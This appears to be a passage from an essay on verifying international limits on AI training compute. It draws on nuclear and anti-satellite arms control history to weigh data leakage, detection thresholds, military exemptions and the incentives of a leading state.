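Nuclear inspectors need to look closely because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States tolerate close inspection because such a plant reveals little about their tanks, aircraft or wider economy. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and by the 1980s the superpowers relied on satellites for much of their military and commercial activity. They tried to negotiate limits three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed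 each time. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information.

AI is not among the 24 technologies, but its data centres resemble satellites more than enrichment plants in this respect. In their later chapter on AI, the two scholars put AI in the same "dead zone" as satellites. But a technology can move out of the dead zone. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos and looked different from space rockets, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. States could try something similar with AI by keeping large training sites apart from military computing.

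### Whether monitoring can report only the result

Supporters of technical verification reply that inspectors do not need to see secrets, because a device could examine everything and report only whether the state complied. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the treaty instead used a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type but revealed no technical details of other missiles.

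Daley calls the equivalent property for AI "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitoring collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he says nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile government.

Even a perfect filter may reveal more than the sensor at the missile factory did. Suppose 100 data centres each report once a day only whether a large training run is under way. The rival would receive 36,500 answers a year and could learn from their pattern how often laboratories start new models, how long the runs last and which sites often break down. It could combine this with satellite images and job advertisements, and stronger AI could later extract more from the stored reports. The reply therefore holds for a single answer but is weaker for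 years of continuous monitoring, which the timing problem seems to require.

States could reduce the leak by having the secretariat keep the daily answers and pass on only the suspicious ones. Coe and Vaynman accept that such a third party could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security, but only if both states trusted it. Governments have some reason not to trust one, since the CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq.

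Better analysis can also make agreement harder. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, and the first state's fear grows. He proposes specifying in advance what each instrument may reveal, testing it for leaks and limiting how long anyone may keep the data. He expects these steps to slow the cycle but not end it.

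### How much doubt to accept

No instrument can measure whether verification is good enough. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain why science could not settle disputes like the one in 1963 between Washington and Moscow over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Seismologists knew that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy and treated any chance of it as unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide every other sign of the test.

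Both sides used real technical evidence. Scientists could narrow the range of reasonable answers by showing how small an explosion the instruments could detect, but they could not determine how large a risk a government should take. The two governments also disagreed about how inspectors would work, as well as about the number of inspections, and each visit would have given the inspectors an opportunity to spy.

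A compute agreement would lead to the same kind of argument. In the simulated tests described earlier, a power meter exposed 87% of the best-concealed training runs within a day. An opponent could say that one forbidden run in eight would escape, and a supporter could answer that the violator would need 93% more compute and would still probably be caught. The figures support both statements. A senator hoping to defeat the treaty could demand a 99% detection rate and present it as an engineering requirement.

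Joint tests could narrow such disputes if they began before governments took firm positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI would need much shorter rounds of development and testing. Daley suggests that experts from both sides agree on which forms of cheating to test, keep sensitive methods secret, and publish their conclusions, stating what remains uncertain.

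### Exempting military sites

Governments might try to save an agreement by exempting military data centres. Harack and colleagues consider a system that perfectly monitors 80% of a state's hardware, and conclude that how much the other 20% matters depends on the agreement's political purpose. It would matter a great deal for an agreement meant to prevent a military surprise.

A country with two million H100-equivalents would have 400,000 of them in the exempt 20%. That is enough for four simultaneous training runs of 100,000 each, the size assumed in the earlier discussion of hidden sites. To keep the exempt capacity below one such run, the limit would have to be under 5%. If the compute needed for a run fell to a third of that within the next year, the limit would have to be under 2%. With the exemption, the state would also not have to hide its site, and no meter would record when the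 breakout began.

A narrower exemption might protect military secrets at less risk. Armed forces do not want a rival to know where their chips are, because the rival could attack those sites. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could run finished models in movable containers whose locations stay secret. Monitoring hardware inside each container would prevent other uses, and both sides would inspect the container at a shared facility before it left. Large-scale AI development would take place only at known sites.

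Under this arrangement, an armed force would keep most of its AI if the agreement collapsed, while its training sites would be exposed to attack. A state would therefore have less reason to break the agreement, and its rival would gain less from striking first. But the proposal assumes that running trained models cannot change the balance of power much, which looks less likely if models gain new abilities from extra computation after training. The monitoring hardware would also have to resist tampering by an army that had sole possession of the container for months.

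### Whether the leading state would agree

If the United States were six months ahead of China and gave 60 days' notice of its next large run, China could use those two months to prepare, and the United States might lose up to a third of its lead. In return, it would receive the same notice of Chinese runs. A leading state that expects its rival to catch up soon may find this a fair exchange.

Daley thinks reciprocal warning is plausible if both states expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A state that believed its lead would be permanent and decisive would have no reason to warn its rival.

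Coe and Vaynman find, however, that if monitoring were perfect and revealed no other secrets, two states could always reach an agreement, even about a weapon that one of them could build quickly and use decisively. The monitoring state would be no worse off than without an agreement, and both would save the cost of arming and of the response to it.

The result applies poorly to AI because the model treats arming purely as an expense. A company that trains a leading AI model also hopes to earn a great deal from it, so its government would give up more by holding back. A duty to declare training avoids part of this loss because the work can continue. That makes it easier to accept than a cap, but it also lets the leader openly reach a decisive capability.

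The leading state's attitude could still change with its politics. In a book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreement possible. Governments that had relied on informal understandings then tend to accept lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China would need intensive verification, and most of the instruments for it would take years to develop after they decided to try.
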